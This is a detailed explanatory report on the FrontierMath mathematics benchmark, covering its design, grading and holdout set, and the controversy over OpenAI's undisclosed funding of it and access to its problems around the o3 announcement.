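# The FrontierMath holdout set and OpenAI's undisclosed funding of the benchmark

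## FrontierMath and why its answers are kept secret

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, almost all unpublished, that the research institute Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. OpenAI paid for the work and has many of the problems and their solutions.

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects and publishes data about AI. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, it began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who catalogued machine-learning models, and became an organisation after the success of their 2022 paper on how much computation goes into training. It keeps databases of chips, data centres and models, runs its own tests of new systems, and takes on commissioned work. Most of its money comes from grants and donations, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*, but it also has contracts with AI companies such as Google and with government agencies.

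A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Testers give every AI model the same tasks and report the share each one gets right. Because the answers are already known, the score is useful only if it predicts how a model will do on other problems of the same kind. If the model or its maker has already had access to the test, the score no longer reliably predicts this, so the answers are kept secret.

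### The four tiers

More than 60 mathematicians helped write the first problems. The launch announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), describes problems that cover most branches of modern mathematics and typically take a specialist hours or days to solve.

Epoch sorts the problems by difficulty. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. These labels are loose, since Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes Tier 3 as roughly research level too. According to the same article, about 20% of the base set is in Tier 1, 40% in Tier 2 and 40% in Tier 3.

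For Tier 4, which came later, Epoch AI asked each mathematician it invited to a two-day symposium to bring a problem that tests mastery of a technique from their own research. The physicist and mathematician Yang-Hui He was one of about thirty who attended the symposium in Berkeley in May 2025. His *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes the target as a problem that a professional might work on, or might give to an advanced postdoc or an exceptionally gifted graduate student. It reports that the best public models were solving about 90% of the tier by the summer of 2026.

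The first version of FrontierMath had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch published ten of the 300 and two of the 50 as samples and kept the other 290 and 48 private. Its scores refer to the private set unless it states otherwise. In June 2026, Epoch corrected the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the new totals as 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4.

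### Posing and grading a problem

The model receives the problem as text, along with instructions that Epoch AI publishes in full. It may reason at length and run Python code to try out ideas or do calculations. Each run can last up to 30 seconds, and nothing stays in memory for the next. An attempt is limited to one million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Once the model has used 660,000 tokens, it must submit an answer in its next message.

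The model gives its answer as a short Python function, answer(), which takes no input and returns one mathematical object, often an integer but sometimes a matrix or a symbolic expression. A program runs the function and compares the result with the stored solution. A match earns one point and anything else earns zero. The model is asked to explain its reasoning, but the explanation does not affect the score.

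This format lets Epoch grade hundreds of answers without a human reader. He contrasts it with First Proof, a project that asks for proofs and issues problems in batches of ten because people have to check the submissions. But *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that problems with numerical answers tend to reward careful calculation with familiar ideas. Its author had helped to select problems for competitions of this type and found creative ones surprisingly hard to write.

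A model can also guess a numerical answer, so Besiroglu and colleagues required problems to be "guessproof", meaning that a solver who skips the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Reviewers check each problem for shortcuts.

### One problem, and a good guess that fails

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* prints five samples with solutions, one from each fifth of the difficulty range. The easiest asks how many nonzero solutions, up to scaling, the equation

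x³y + y³z + z³x = 0

has over the finite field with 5¹⁸ elements. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide as usual. This one has about 3.8 trillion. A solution is a triple (x, y, z), not all zero, and "up to scaling" means that triples which differ only by a common factor count once.

Trying every combination would take far too much computation. The counting program that Epoch prints with the solution goes through all pairs of values for two of the unknowns, and here there are about 10²⁵ pairs. The program runs easily on small fields, but extrapolating from those results gives the wrong answer. It finds 6 solutions in the field of 5 elements, 26 in the field of 25, and 126 in the field of 125, each one more than the size of the field. The same pattern would give 5¹⁸ + 1, or 3,814,697,265,626, for the field in this problem.

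The correct route uses a theorem about curves over finite fields (one of the Weil conjectures, which kept the name after mathematicians proved them). For this curve, the number of solutions over the field with 5ⁿ elements is

5ⁿ + 1 − (α₁ⁿ + α₂ⁿ + … + α₆ⁿ),

where the α's are six fixed complex numbers, each of absolute value √5. The three small counts are just enough to determine them: they are the six sixth roots of −125. When n is not a multiple of 6, their nth powers cancel and the simple pattern holds. A cautious solver who went on to the fields of 625 and 3,125 elements would see the wrong formula confirmed twice more. It first breaks at n = 6. At n = 18, each of the six powers equals −5⁹, so the count is 5¹⁸ + 6·5⁹ + 1, or 3,814,708,984,376. The guess misses by about three parts in a million and scores zero.

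In the comments under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the contributor who wrote another of the five sample problems said that the problems "vary greatly in guessability", and that some contributors had taken the requirement that answers be hard to guess more seriously than others.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives some evidence of how often a model gets an answer by luck. A researcher picked ten problems that no model had ever solved and ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on each another hundred times. It solved none. If each try had a 1% chance of a lucky correct answer, the thousand tries should have produced about ten. The test favors the benchmark, because any problem that was easy to guess had probably been solved already and so left out.

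### Scaffolds, compute and repeated attempts

Two testers can give the same model the same problems and honestly report different scores. One reason is the scaffold, the software around the model that sets its prompt, tools, token limits and way of submitting answers. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

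Another is test-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer questions rather than to train. *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2026) reviews techniques for using more of it. Without altering the model, a tester can let it generate hundreds of candidate answers and select among them, or have it criticise and revise its own work. Allowing more text can also help. When Epoch AI gave GPT-5 ten times the usual token limit, its score on Tiers 1–3 rose from 25% to 29%. Some of that rise was probably chance, since the model had hit the old limit on only 3% of the problems.

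A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. The measure pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is the ordinary score from a single try. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that uses more computation, solved six of the 48 private Tier 4 problems (13%) in each of two runs. Together the runs solved eight different problems, for a pass@2 of 17%. The gap widens with more attempts. On Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI found that GPT-5 solved 29% of problems in one attempt and 46% at least once in 32 attempts. Readers therefore need to know k to compare scores.

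None of this requires anyone to have seen the test beforehand.

### How knowledge of a test inflates a score

Contamination means that test material has reached a model's training data, so that its score overstates its ability. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes. Text collected from the web for training may include the benchmark's own files or a blog post that works through its questions. Practice questions for a later stage of training may resemble the test too closely. Contamination is often accidental, but some developers include test items on purpose. Rewording the items does not solve the problem, because a paraphrase keeps the structure of the original.

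The effect can be large. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was trained on 15,000 clean examples, the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six whole benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 53% on those benchmarks, against 42% for the clean one. Its score was higher by 18 points on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition with integer answers (40% against 22%), but no higher on another competition set. Models in public use show the same weakness. *NitiBench+* (2026) recounts that when researchers rebuilt a well-known arithmetic benchmark in private, several families of models did up to 13 percent worse on the new version.

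Tuning against the test means using test scores to choose between models or methods during development, without training on the test itself. For example, a team might train a mathematics model with each of two recipes, run both models on the benchmark, and keep the recipe with the higher score. A month later it might do the same with two mixtures of training data, then with two prompts. Each choice slightly favours whatever works on those particular problems. Anyone with access to the training data can search it for test items, but the search would not reveal this kind of tuning, because it adds no test items to the data.

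If a developer tests twenty versions of a model on 290 problems, and each version would solve 30% of an endless supply of similar problems, chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. The best of the twenty will score about 35% on average, so reporting that version's score adds about five points through selection alone. Real versions of one model tend to fail on the same problems, which narrows the spread. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls the gap between the winner's score and its performance on fresh data the "winner's curse".

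Developers can overfit to a benchmark without acting in bad faith. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that when a whole field works to improve on a popular benchmark, the techniques that survive are the ones that suit it. This can happen even if developers never see the problems, because each reported score reveals a little about them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a contest built on abstract puzzles, whose organisers had by 2024 reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks and acknowledged the risk. A developer who has the problems and worked solutions can go much further by looking up which problems its model failed, reading the intended methods, and commissioning practice material on those techniques.

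It is less clear how much tuning matters in practice. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) found that tuning small image and language models this way consistently inflated their scores, but by no more than the ordinary variation between training runs, and the top-ranked model never changed. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that contamination raised scores across 47 public models but mostly left their order unchanged. These results are reassuring for someone who only wants to know which model is best, but they help less with FrontierMath, where people read the percentage itself as a sign of how much hard mathematics a machine can do. The tuning experiments also used small models and a modest search, so they don't show how much a large laboratory could gain over months of development.

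### The holdout set

Contamination and tuning both lead to overfitting, where a model does better on test problems its developer has seen than on equally hard ones the developer hasn't seen. To detect this, the tester needs problems the developer hasn't seen, so it keeps back part of the test as a holdout set. In FrontierMath, the holdout set is the part of the private set whose solutions Epoch withholds from OpenAI. For Tier 4, Epoch also withholds the problem statements.

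In a hypothetical example, the keeper of a 240-problem benchmark picks 40 problems at random to keep secret and gives a company the other 200 with their solutions. The company's next model solves 80 of the 200 (40%) but only 6 of the 40 (15%). If the model were as good on unseen problems as on seen ones, it would have solved about 16 of the 40, and would score 6 or fewer by chance less than once in a thousand times. So much of the 40% is due to the company's access to the problems, and 15% is the better forecast for new ones. The gap isn't enough to tell whether the company trained on the 200 problems or only tuned the model against them.

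The inference depends on the two parts being equally hard, so the keeper draws the held-out questions at random. Some benchmark makers also test the split before relying on it. *NitiBench+*, a test of Thai legal knowledge, ran 13 models on both parts and found that the two parts ranked the models almost identically. It treats a new model that does far better on the part open to developers as having been exposed to that part.

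A holdout also becomes less reliable with repeated use, since a developer who sees the holdout score after every new version can begin to tune against that too. Kaggle, which runs machine-learning competitions, addresses this by splitting the hidden test into two portions. Entrants see a live score on one portion throughout the contest, and as *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* explains, they learn their score on the other only after the contest ends.

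## The launch and the o3 announcement, November to December 2024

### Recruiting the mathematicians

Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software company GitHub, paid for the pilot of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The early work focused on problems in the style of the mathematical Olympiads, competitions for gifted school students. An adviser to the project at the time later recalled urging Epoch to aim for research mathematics instead. Epoch approached several possible funders for a larger set, and OpenAI agreed to pay. The writing began around September 2024.

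By the launch in November, more than 60 mathematicians had taken part. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* puts the number above 70. Besiroglu and colleagues list professors, question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, among the participants.

Epoch advertised for contributors on LinkedIn. A reader who later went back to the advertisements reported that they offered $300 to $1,000 a problem, depending on quality. Full-time contributors would also get $2,000 a month for two to four months, and a project lead would earn $200,000 a year on a contract of about seven months. The plan seems to have been for about 1,000 problems. OpenAI commissioned 300, which at those rates would come to $90,000 to $300,000 in fees, modest pay for problems that can take a specialist days to solve.

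Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to discuss their problems by email, write them up in Overleaf (a website for drafting papers together), or test them in Colab (Google's service for running Python in a browser). Each of these can leave a copy on another company's servers, and Google's models were among those Epoch meant to test.

These strict rules gave contributors reason to think that nobody outside Epoch would have the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* cites a post on the forum LessWrong, according to which most contributors believed that their work would stay private and that only Epoch would use it. Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director at the time, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was paying, and had not told them which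 one.

### The launch

Epoch announced FrontierMath on 8 November 2024. Besiroglu and colleagues had tested six leading models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. None solved more than 2% of the problems. On GSM-8K and MATH, two older and easier mathematics benchmarks, the top models already scored above 90%.

The announcement referred to "hundreds" of problems. The 26 November version, which OpenAI used for o3, had 180, according to an Epoch statement quoted by BusinessGhana. On a set of that size, 2% is three or four problems. More attempts raised scores a little. In *o3, Oh My*, the blogger thezvi quotes a later post in which Besiroglu put o1-preview's pass@8 at about 6%.

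Epoch also reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In December, Besiroglu told TIME that about 10% of the problems probably had incorrect solutions and that Epoch was trying to get that down to 5% (Pillay, 2024, *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*). The 2026 audit found errors in 42% of the problems.

Comments from well-known mathematicians did much to establish the benchmark's reputation. Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, thought the only near-term way to solve the problems without a specialist in the area would be to combine a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, with AI and algebra software. He also said, "I think they will resist AIs for several years at least." Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, said the questions he had seen "all looked like things I had no idea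 how to solve", and thought getting even one right was well beyond the AI of the time. Evan Chen, an IMO coach, said most of the problems looked "well above my pay grade".

The press presented secrecy as the safeguard against cheating. eWeek wrote that the problems were unpublished "to eliminate the data contamination concerns" of earlier benchmarks. Ars Technica reported that they were kept unpublished so that AI companies could not train against them. Both outlets assumed that the companies did not have the unpublished problems.

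Many readers assumed the same. One commenter on the programming forum Hacker News believed Epoch would keep the questions and answers fully private and be the only one to run the test. The commenter's remaining worry was that a company might take the questions from its API logs, the records of what customers send to its models. An outside tester can't fully remove that risk, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's servers. But the logs would contain only the questions and the model's answers, not Epoch's solutions.

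At the launch, Epoch did not mention OpenAI's part in the project. The announcement on its website now ends with thanks to OpenAI and a conflict-of-interest statement, but Epoch added both later.

### The livestream of 20 December

OpenAI presented o3 on the last of twelve days of product announcements. Fortune (2024) reported that only safety researchers could apply for access and that OpenAI had not confirmed a public release date. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so outsiders could not check the result for nearly four months.

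Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, presented the scores. He began with programming, competition mathematics and science, where o3 scored close to the maximum on several tests, and said the field needed harder benchmarks. He then turned to FrontierMath, which he said was "considered today the toughest mathematical benchmark out there". He said that its problems were novel and unpublished, that a single one would take professional mathematicians hours or even days, and that every model then available scored below 2%.

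Chen then gave o3's result, saying "in aggressive test time settings we're able to get over 25%", according to the automatic captions reproduced in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*. Press reports later quoted the phrase as "aggressive test-time compute settings", for example in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025). In the captions, the word "compute" appears a few minutes earlier, where Chen describes the settings behind o3's score on programming contests. Both versions mean that OpenAI had let the model use an unusually large amount of computation on each problem, though Chen did not say how much.

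The chart showed 25.2% for o3 and 2.0% for the best earlier model. Nobody on the stream mentioned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark or had the solutions.

On X the same day, Nat McAleese of OpenAI addressed the worry that scores this high might come from contamination. He wrote that some test sets were, thankfully, "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated", and named FrontierMath and the ARC puzzles. He also called the FrontierMath problems "well-established", though the benchmark was only six weeks old, and "held-out", which can mean two things. A company can have the problems and leave them out of training, in which case outsiders have to trust its word, or somebody else can keep the problems where the company can't get at them. Anyone who had followed the launch would have assumed that McAleese meant the second, but OpenAI had most of the FrontierMath problems, so only the first could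 be true of those.

### The two shades of bar

OpenAI drew o3's bar in two shades of blue. The light part reached 25.2%, while the dark part had no number and viewers estimated it by eye at about 7 or 8%. Nobody explained this chart's shading during the stream.

The best clue came from OpenAI's earlier charts. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) pointed out that when OpenAI introduced o1, the model before o3, the caption said the solid bars showed the score for a single attempt and the shaded region showed the score for a majority vote over 64 attempts. The researcher who presented o3-mini, a smaller model announced on the same stream as o3, also seems to have said that the solid bars in one of its charts were pass@1, although the stream's captions garble the term.

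In a majority vote, the model attempts the same problem many times and submits its most common answer. The grader checks only that answer, so a majority vote is stricter than pass@64. For the same reason, Besiroglu could call the 25.2% a "Pass@1" result, as he did on X, even if the model had produced many answers before submitting one.

Voting can account for a gap as wide as the one in the chart. Suppose a model finds the right answer a third of the time on a quarter of the problems, and never on the rest. It will average about 8% with one attempt per problem. Over 64 attempts, the right answer to each problem in that quarter comes up about 21 times. The wrong answers are usually large numbers that differ from one attempt to the next, so the right one wins the vote and the score rises to 25%. Voting fails when many attempts make the same mistake and reach the same wrong answer, as they might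 with the false pattern 5¹⁸ + 1 in the sample problem about finite fields.

Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* instead interpreted the dark part of the bars as a low-compute mode, in which o3 tried each problem 6 times and picked the best result, and the light part as a high-compute mode with about 1,000 tries. Those numbers match the ones OpenAI used for ARC, but there is no evidence that OpenAI also used them for FrontierMath. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, later wrote that Epoch did not know what the higher scores meant. He listed extreme compute, tools, scaffolding and majority voting as possible factors.

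The shading affects how large the advance looks. The earlier models' 2% came from tests Epoch ran under its own conditions. o3 did about four times as well as those models by the dark bar, which may be the fairer comparison, and more than twelve times as well by the light bar. Either would have been a large step in six weeks, but most of the coverage used only the light bar's figure.

OpenAI also left out the number of attempts and the cost. Galois' *o3, Frontier Math, and the Future of Mathematics* mentions outside estimates of tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for the whole benchmark. Besiroglu told Pillay that the cost of testing a model could quickly reach $1,000 to $10,000.

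The 25.2% score cannot come from a single run over the full set of 180 problems, because 45 correct answers make 25.0% and 46 make 25.6%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs or used a slightly different number of problems.

The ARC result, which OpenAI announced minutes later, came with much more detail. The president of the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind that benchmark, joined the stream and said his organisation had verified the scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives 75.7% for a run within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% for one with 172 times as much compute. The foundation also published the number of samples per task, 6 and 1,024 respectively, and disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model on part of ARC's public training set. OpenAI ran the FrontierMath test itself, and nobody from Epoch appeared on the stream.

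### Confusion over difficulty

Tao and Gowers had been talking about the hardest part of the benchmark in November, but after the stream many people used their comments to judge o3's 25% score. It seemed astonishing that a model had solved a quarter of the problems within weeks, when problems that defeated Fields medallists were supposed to take AI years to solve. Someone who appeared to be one of the benchmark's authors explained on Reddit that Tao had received only problems from Tier 3, then the top level. Interconnects, which had quoted both medallists in its article on o3, added a note saying so the same day.

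Epoch's announcement had said that the medallists reviewed "some of the research-level problems". This was accurate, but the announcement didn't break the problems down by difficulty, and a reader could easily think the whole set was research-level.

The breakdown reached a wide audience only after o3's score. Besiroglu wrote on X that roughly 25% of the problems were in Tier 1, at the level of the IMO or the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. Another 50% were in Tier 2 and needed graduate-level knowledge, and the last 25% were the research problems of Tier 3. He told Pillay that an "extremely gifted" high-school student could in theory solve the easiest quarter. (Tier 3 makes up a larger share of the finished base set.)

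On that split, a model that solved every Tier 1 problem and nothing else would score 25%. OpenAI did not publish o3's results by tier. Glazer wrote on 21 December that o3 had solved problems in all three tiers but probably still struggled with the hardest Tier 3 problems. He did not say how many it had solved in each tier. Galois thought it reasonable to assume that many of o3's successes were in Tier 1. A breakdown would have meant little for the six models tested in November, since each had solved a handful of problems at most.

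Comparing Tier 1 with the IMO also caused problems, because a model could do well on Tier 1 and still fail at the IMO. Evan Chen had explained in a blog post two days after the launch that competition problems should need a creative idea, little calculation and no specialist knowledge. FrontierMath problems need a creative idea too, but they call for a lot of calculation and specialist knowledge, because an AI system can run code and has been trained on much of the literature. An IMO contestant must also prove the result, while FrontierMath checks only the final answer.

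Even Glazer, who knew the problems best, misjudged the 25% score at first. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that he was shocked when asked about it the day after the announcement, and that he expected o3 to "crush the IMO" and win an easy gold medal. The essay also describes trying o3-mini a few weeks later. Although o3-mini's FrontierMath scores were close to o3's, it was nowhere near that level and apparently could not solve a single recent IMO problem. This was the ordinary chat version, which had much less time to reason than the one OpenAI tested, so the comparison isn't exact.

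The public had even less to go on. Most of the five sample problems need so much background that an outsider can't tell how hard they are. The Second Thoughts essayist, who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, couldn't make sense of FrontierMath problems. Few people with the right background seem to have read the samples closely. The first contained a faulty formula that, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, made the question meaningless as written, and it was online for four months before anyone reported it.

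The result still came sooner than Besiroglu had expected. He knew the mix of problems and had forecast a score of 25% by the end of 2025, with an 80% range of 14 to 60%. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, called the score "far better than our team expected so soon after release". On 21 December, a day after the stream, Besiroglu announced Tier 4. Glazer began looking for small teams of mathematicians who would spend six weeks on each problem, and for people to find shortcuts that a model might use to avoid the intended difficulty.

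### The acknowledgement in the paper

The FrontierMath paper first mentioned OpenAI in its fifth version, which Epoch AI uploaded on the day of the o3 announcement. The upload came about seven hours before the announcement stream, which began at 10:01 according to programmer Simon Willison's live blog. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch says it asked before the November launch but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement.

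Besiroglu thanked OpenAI on X the same day and wrote that it had "recently" allowed Epoch to share the news. He also said the money for the holdout set had come from elsewhere. In January, Epoch said that OpenAI had commissioned those problems too and would own them.

Epoch did not tell the contributors about the change to the paper that day, and according to the LessWrong post that The Decoder cites, they still did not know about it after the o3 announcement. Pillay's article, published four days after the stream, drew on an interview with Besiroglu. It reports the 25.2% score and explains that Epoch keeps the problems private to avoid contamination, but does not mention OpenAI's funding.

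The new text, which The Decoder describes as a footnote, was one sentence: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Readers could take "support" to mean money, technical advice, or free use of OpenAI's models. They could not tell from the sentence that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

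## The funding disclosure and the dispute over it, January 2025

### A post on LessWrong and Epoch's replies

The new sentence in the FrontierMath paper attracted little notice until mid-January. A LessWrong post by meemi, whose profile describes a 20-year-old aspiring AI safety researcher, then brought it to wider attention. The post was online by 08:25 UTC on 19 January 2025, when a user named bruce summarized it on the Effective Altruism Forum.

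In the post, meemi stated that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that some of the paper's named authors apparently did not know this. The post also made two claims that were more serious but had weaker evidence. meemi had heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers and used them "for validation", which usually means checking models during development. meemi also knew of no agreement to stop OpenAI from training on them, and had "slight evidence" that there wasn't one.

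Besiroglu answered in the comments. He confirmed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had a large part of the problems and solutions, and said the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing this. He called the lack of openness a mistake and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally. He also mentioned a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen.

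Glazer commented on Reddit around the same time, and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* reprints his comments. He confirmed that OpenAI had the dataset and had used it to test o3 in-house. He personally thought the 25% score was "legit", meaning that OpenAI had not trained on the problems, and he saw no incentive for the company to lie about its internal results. But he said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on a holdout set it was still developing.

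TechCrunch reported the dispute on 19 January. By then, Carina Hong, a mathematics student at Stanford, had written on X that six mathematicians who made significant contributions to FrontierMath had not known that OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most of the six told her they weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

Fortune followed on 21 January with an article by Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*. The title quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies' claims, on OpenAI's presentation of o3. He wanted the company to reveal its business arrangements with Epoch and how much it had trained "directly or indirectly" on the material. Fortune had asked OpenAI whether it used its access in training o3, but OpenAI had not yet answered.

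On 23 January Epoch published a clarification of the contract, and Besiroglu apologised. By the next day bruce had updated the summary with a denial from OpenAI's McAleese, who had called FrontierMath uncontaminated in December.

### The terms of the contract

Epoch AI says in the clarification that OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems for testing AI systems and provided funding and technical expertise. OpenAI owns the problems, as clients usually own work they commission. It also has the solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the statements. Friedman had paid only for the pilot. OpenAI had also commissioned the harder problems that became Tier 4.

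Epoch may test any company's models on the 300 problems and publish the results. It may not share the questions or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It also needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly as the sponsor.

One LessWrong reader asked how much OpenAI had paid. Another estimated the cost of the benchmark at $400,000 to $2 million, based on Epoch's job advertisements. That estimate is probably too high for what OpenAI bought, because the advertisements described plans for about 1,000 problems.

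The ban on sharing put OpenAI's competitors at a disadvantage, though a smaller one than some critics first thought. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises Elon Musk's company xAI, confirmed that companies like xAI could not get the problems. Marcus took this to mean that competitors could not try the benchmark. He later corrected himself, saying that they could take the test but only OpenAI had the problems and solutions. *AI #100* (2025), an issue of thezvi's newsletter that collects these exchanges, argues that a company that can run most of the test itself, as often as it likes, is still in a much better position than one that has to ask Epoch for each score.

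Besiroglu sent thezvi an account of what OpenAI had received and when. Epoch delivered about 200 of the 300 commissioned problems in early December 2024. Epoch and OpenAI then agreed that 50 of the remaining 100 would form the holdout set. Epoch paused deliveries while they worked out the details, so OpenAI still had about 200 problems at the time of the dispute. By 23 January the mathematicians had finished about 70 of the remaining 100, and Epoch had not yet chosen the 50 for the holdout set. Under the plan, OpenAI would eventually have full solutions to 250 of the 300.

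### Conflicting accounts of the holdout set

Besiroglu's first reply gave the impression that the holdout set already existed, because he wrote in the present tense that it "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". Glazer corrected this almost immediately, telling Reddit users that Epoch was still developing the set, and bruce added a note saying the same on 19 January.

Besiroglu's wording had some basis, since OpenAI did lack about 100 of the problems. But Epoch had not finished writing them, had not decided which to hold back, and had not tested any model on them. Readers who relied on his reply would have thought that Epoch could already check o3's score. meemi pointed out the mismatch on LessWrong. Marcus complained that OpenAI had not let Epoch test o3 on the holdout set, which did not yet exist.

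The holdout problems could also be "unseen", as Glazer promised, only the first time OpenAI tested a model on them. He wrote that OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure to the holdout problems" and added, "This will be airtight." According to the plan that Besiroglu sent to thezvi, OpenAI would receive the 50 statements, run its own model on them and send the outputs to Epoch for grading. After the first test, OpenAI would have the questions and could pay mathematicians to answer them.

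Epoch also made conflicting statements about who paid for the set, naming independent funders in December and OpenAI in January. It may have planned a separate set and then decided to take the 50 from the commissioned problems instead, but this is a guess, because Epoch did not mention the earlier statement in its clarification. The January statement is more reliable, because Epoch wrote it to correct the record and it fits the delivery figures.

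### Conflicting accounts of the secrecy clause

Besiroglu first wrote that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source". Four days later, Epoch AI wrote that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

Both can be true if the contract only protected OpenAI's name. Besiroglu's first reply supports this reading, because he also said in it that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was providing funding, without naming the laboratory. Epoch could therefore have told all of them the same thing, so the contract doesn't excuse its failure to do so, whether that was a decision or an oversight.

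It is less clear what Epoch could have said about access. In his first reply, Besiroglu said that the contract also covered OpenAI's having most of the data. The clarification doesn't settle whether Epoch could have told contributors that an unnamed sponsor would receive their solutions. That may have mattered more than the sponsor's name to a mathematician deciding whether to take part.

The contract also does not explain why Epoch AI didn't disclose more in the month after the o3 announcement. By then, OpenAI had agreed to let Epoch name it, and Epoch thanked the company in public. Epoch acknowledges that it did not explain the ownership and access arrangements at that point.

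Commenters disagreed about why OpenAI had wanted secrecy. Ozzie Gooen found it odd that the contract forbade disclosure before o3 and allowed it afterwards. He wrote that the delay might have won OpenAI a little extra publicity but now made the company look worse, and he couldn't tell whether the cause was malice or carelessness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, thought OpenAI might benefit from research announcements with hidden complications, because supporters can believe the result while sceptics dismiss the complication as trivial. In *AI #100*, thezvi prefers a more mundane explanation, supposing that OpenAI probably demands confidentiality from everyone who sells it data, that nobody there thought about how a public benchmark differs, and that Epoch did not push hard enough. This explanation requires the fewest assumptions, but thezvi had no inside knowledge of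 the negotiations.

### How access could help without training

Besiroglu's assurance was about training, and many readers thought this missed most of the problem. Delip Rao, a machine-learning researcher, wrote that a company can contaminate a model without putting the test into its training set. A LessWrong user called plex argued in more detail that a company that gets one score from Epoch for each finished model can measure its progress, but a company that has the problems and answers can also test dozens of small experimental models and half-trained versions, see which changes help, and build on those. Plex thought most progress came from this second kind of testing.

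This is the tuning against the test described earlier. Besides inflating scores, it may speed up research and make the models better at mathematics in general, which is unwelcome to anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast.

FrontierMath was a poor tool for this in late 2024, though, because most models could solve hardly any of the problems. A model with a true success rate of 2% gets three or four of 180 problems right, and chance typically moves its score by about one percentage point. A researcher could not have told a recipe that produced a 2% success rate from one that produced 3%. At o3's level the typical error is about three points, so a researcher could detect a large improvement but not a small one. Running both versions on the same problems, or running them several times, would help somewhat. So plex's argument applies better to models after o3, which solved enough problems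 for a score to be informative.

*Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, an essay posted on LessWrong on 19 January, raises a more technical possibility involving process reward models, which are AI models that grade the individual steps of another model's reasoning. A developer can use such a grader to decide which approach the main model should pursue, or to reward good reasoning during training. But the developer first has to find out whether the grader can judge hard mathematics, and few hard problems come with reliable solutions.

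FrontierMath could fill that gap. Suppose a model attempts one of the problems fifty times and gets it right in five. The developer asks a grader to rank the fifty attempts and checks whether the five correct ones come near the top. After doing this for many problems with several graders, the developer keeps the best grader and uses it to train the next model on other material. The next model is better because of the FrontierMath problems, even though none of them enters the training data. The essay does not allege that OpenAI did this, only that a promise not to train on the problems would permit it.

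The benchmark's usefulness for this purpose depends on what the "solutions" contained. One reader asked Besiroglu whether OpenAI had the full written arguments or only the final answers and the code for checking them. Final answers are enough for the ranking exercise above. With the written arguments, a developer could also check whether the grader accepts the right steps and see which techniques were needed for the problems a model failed.

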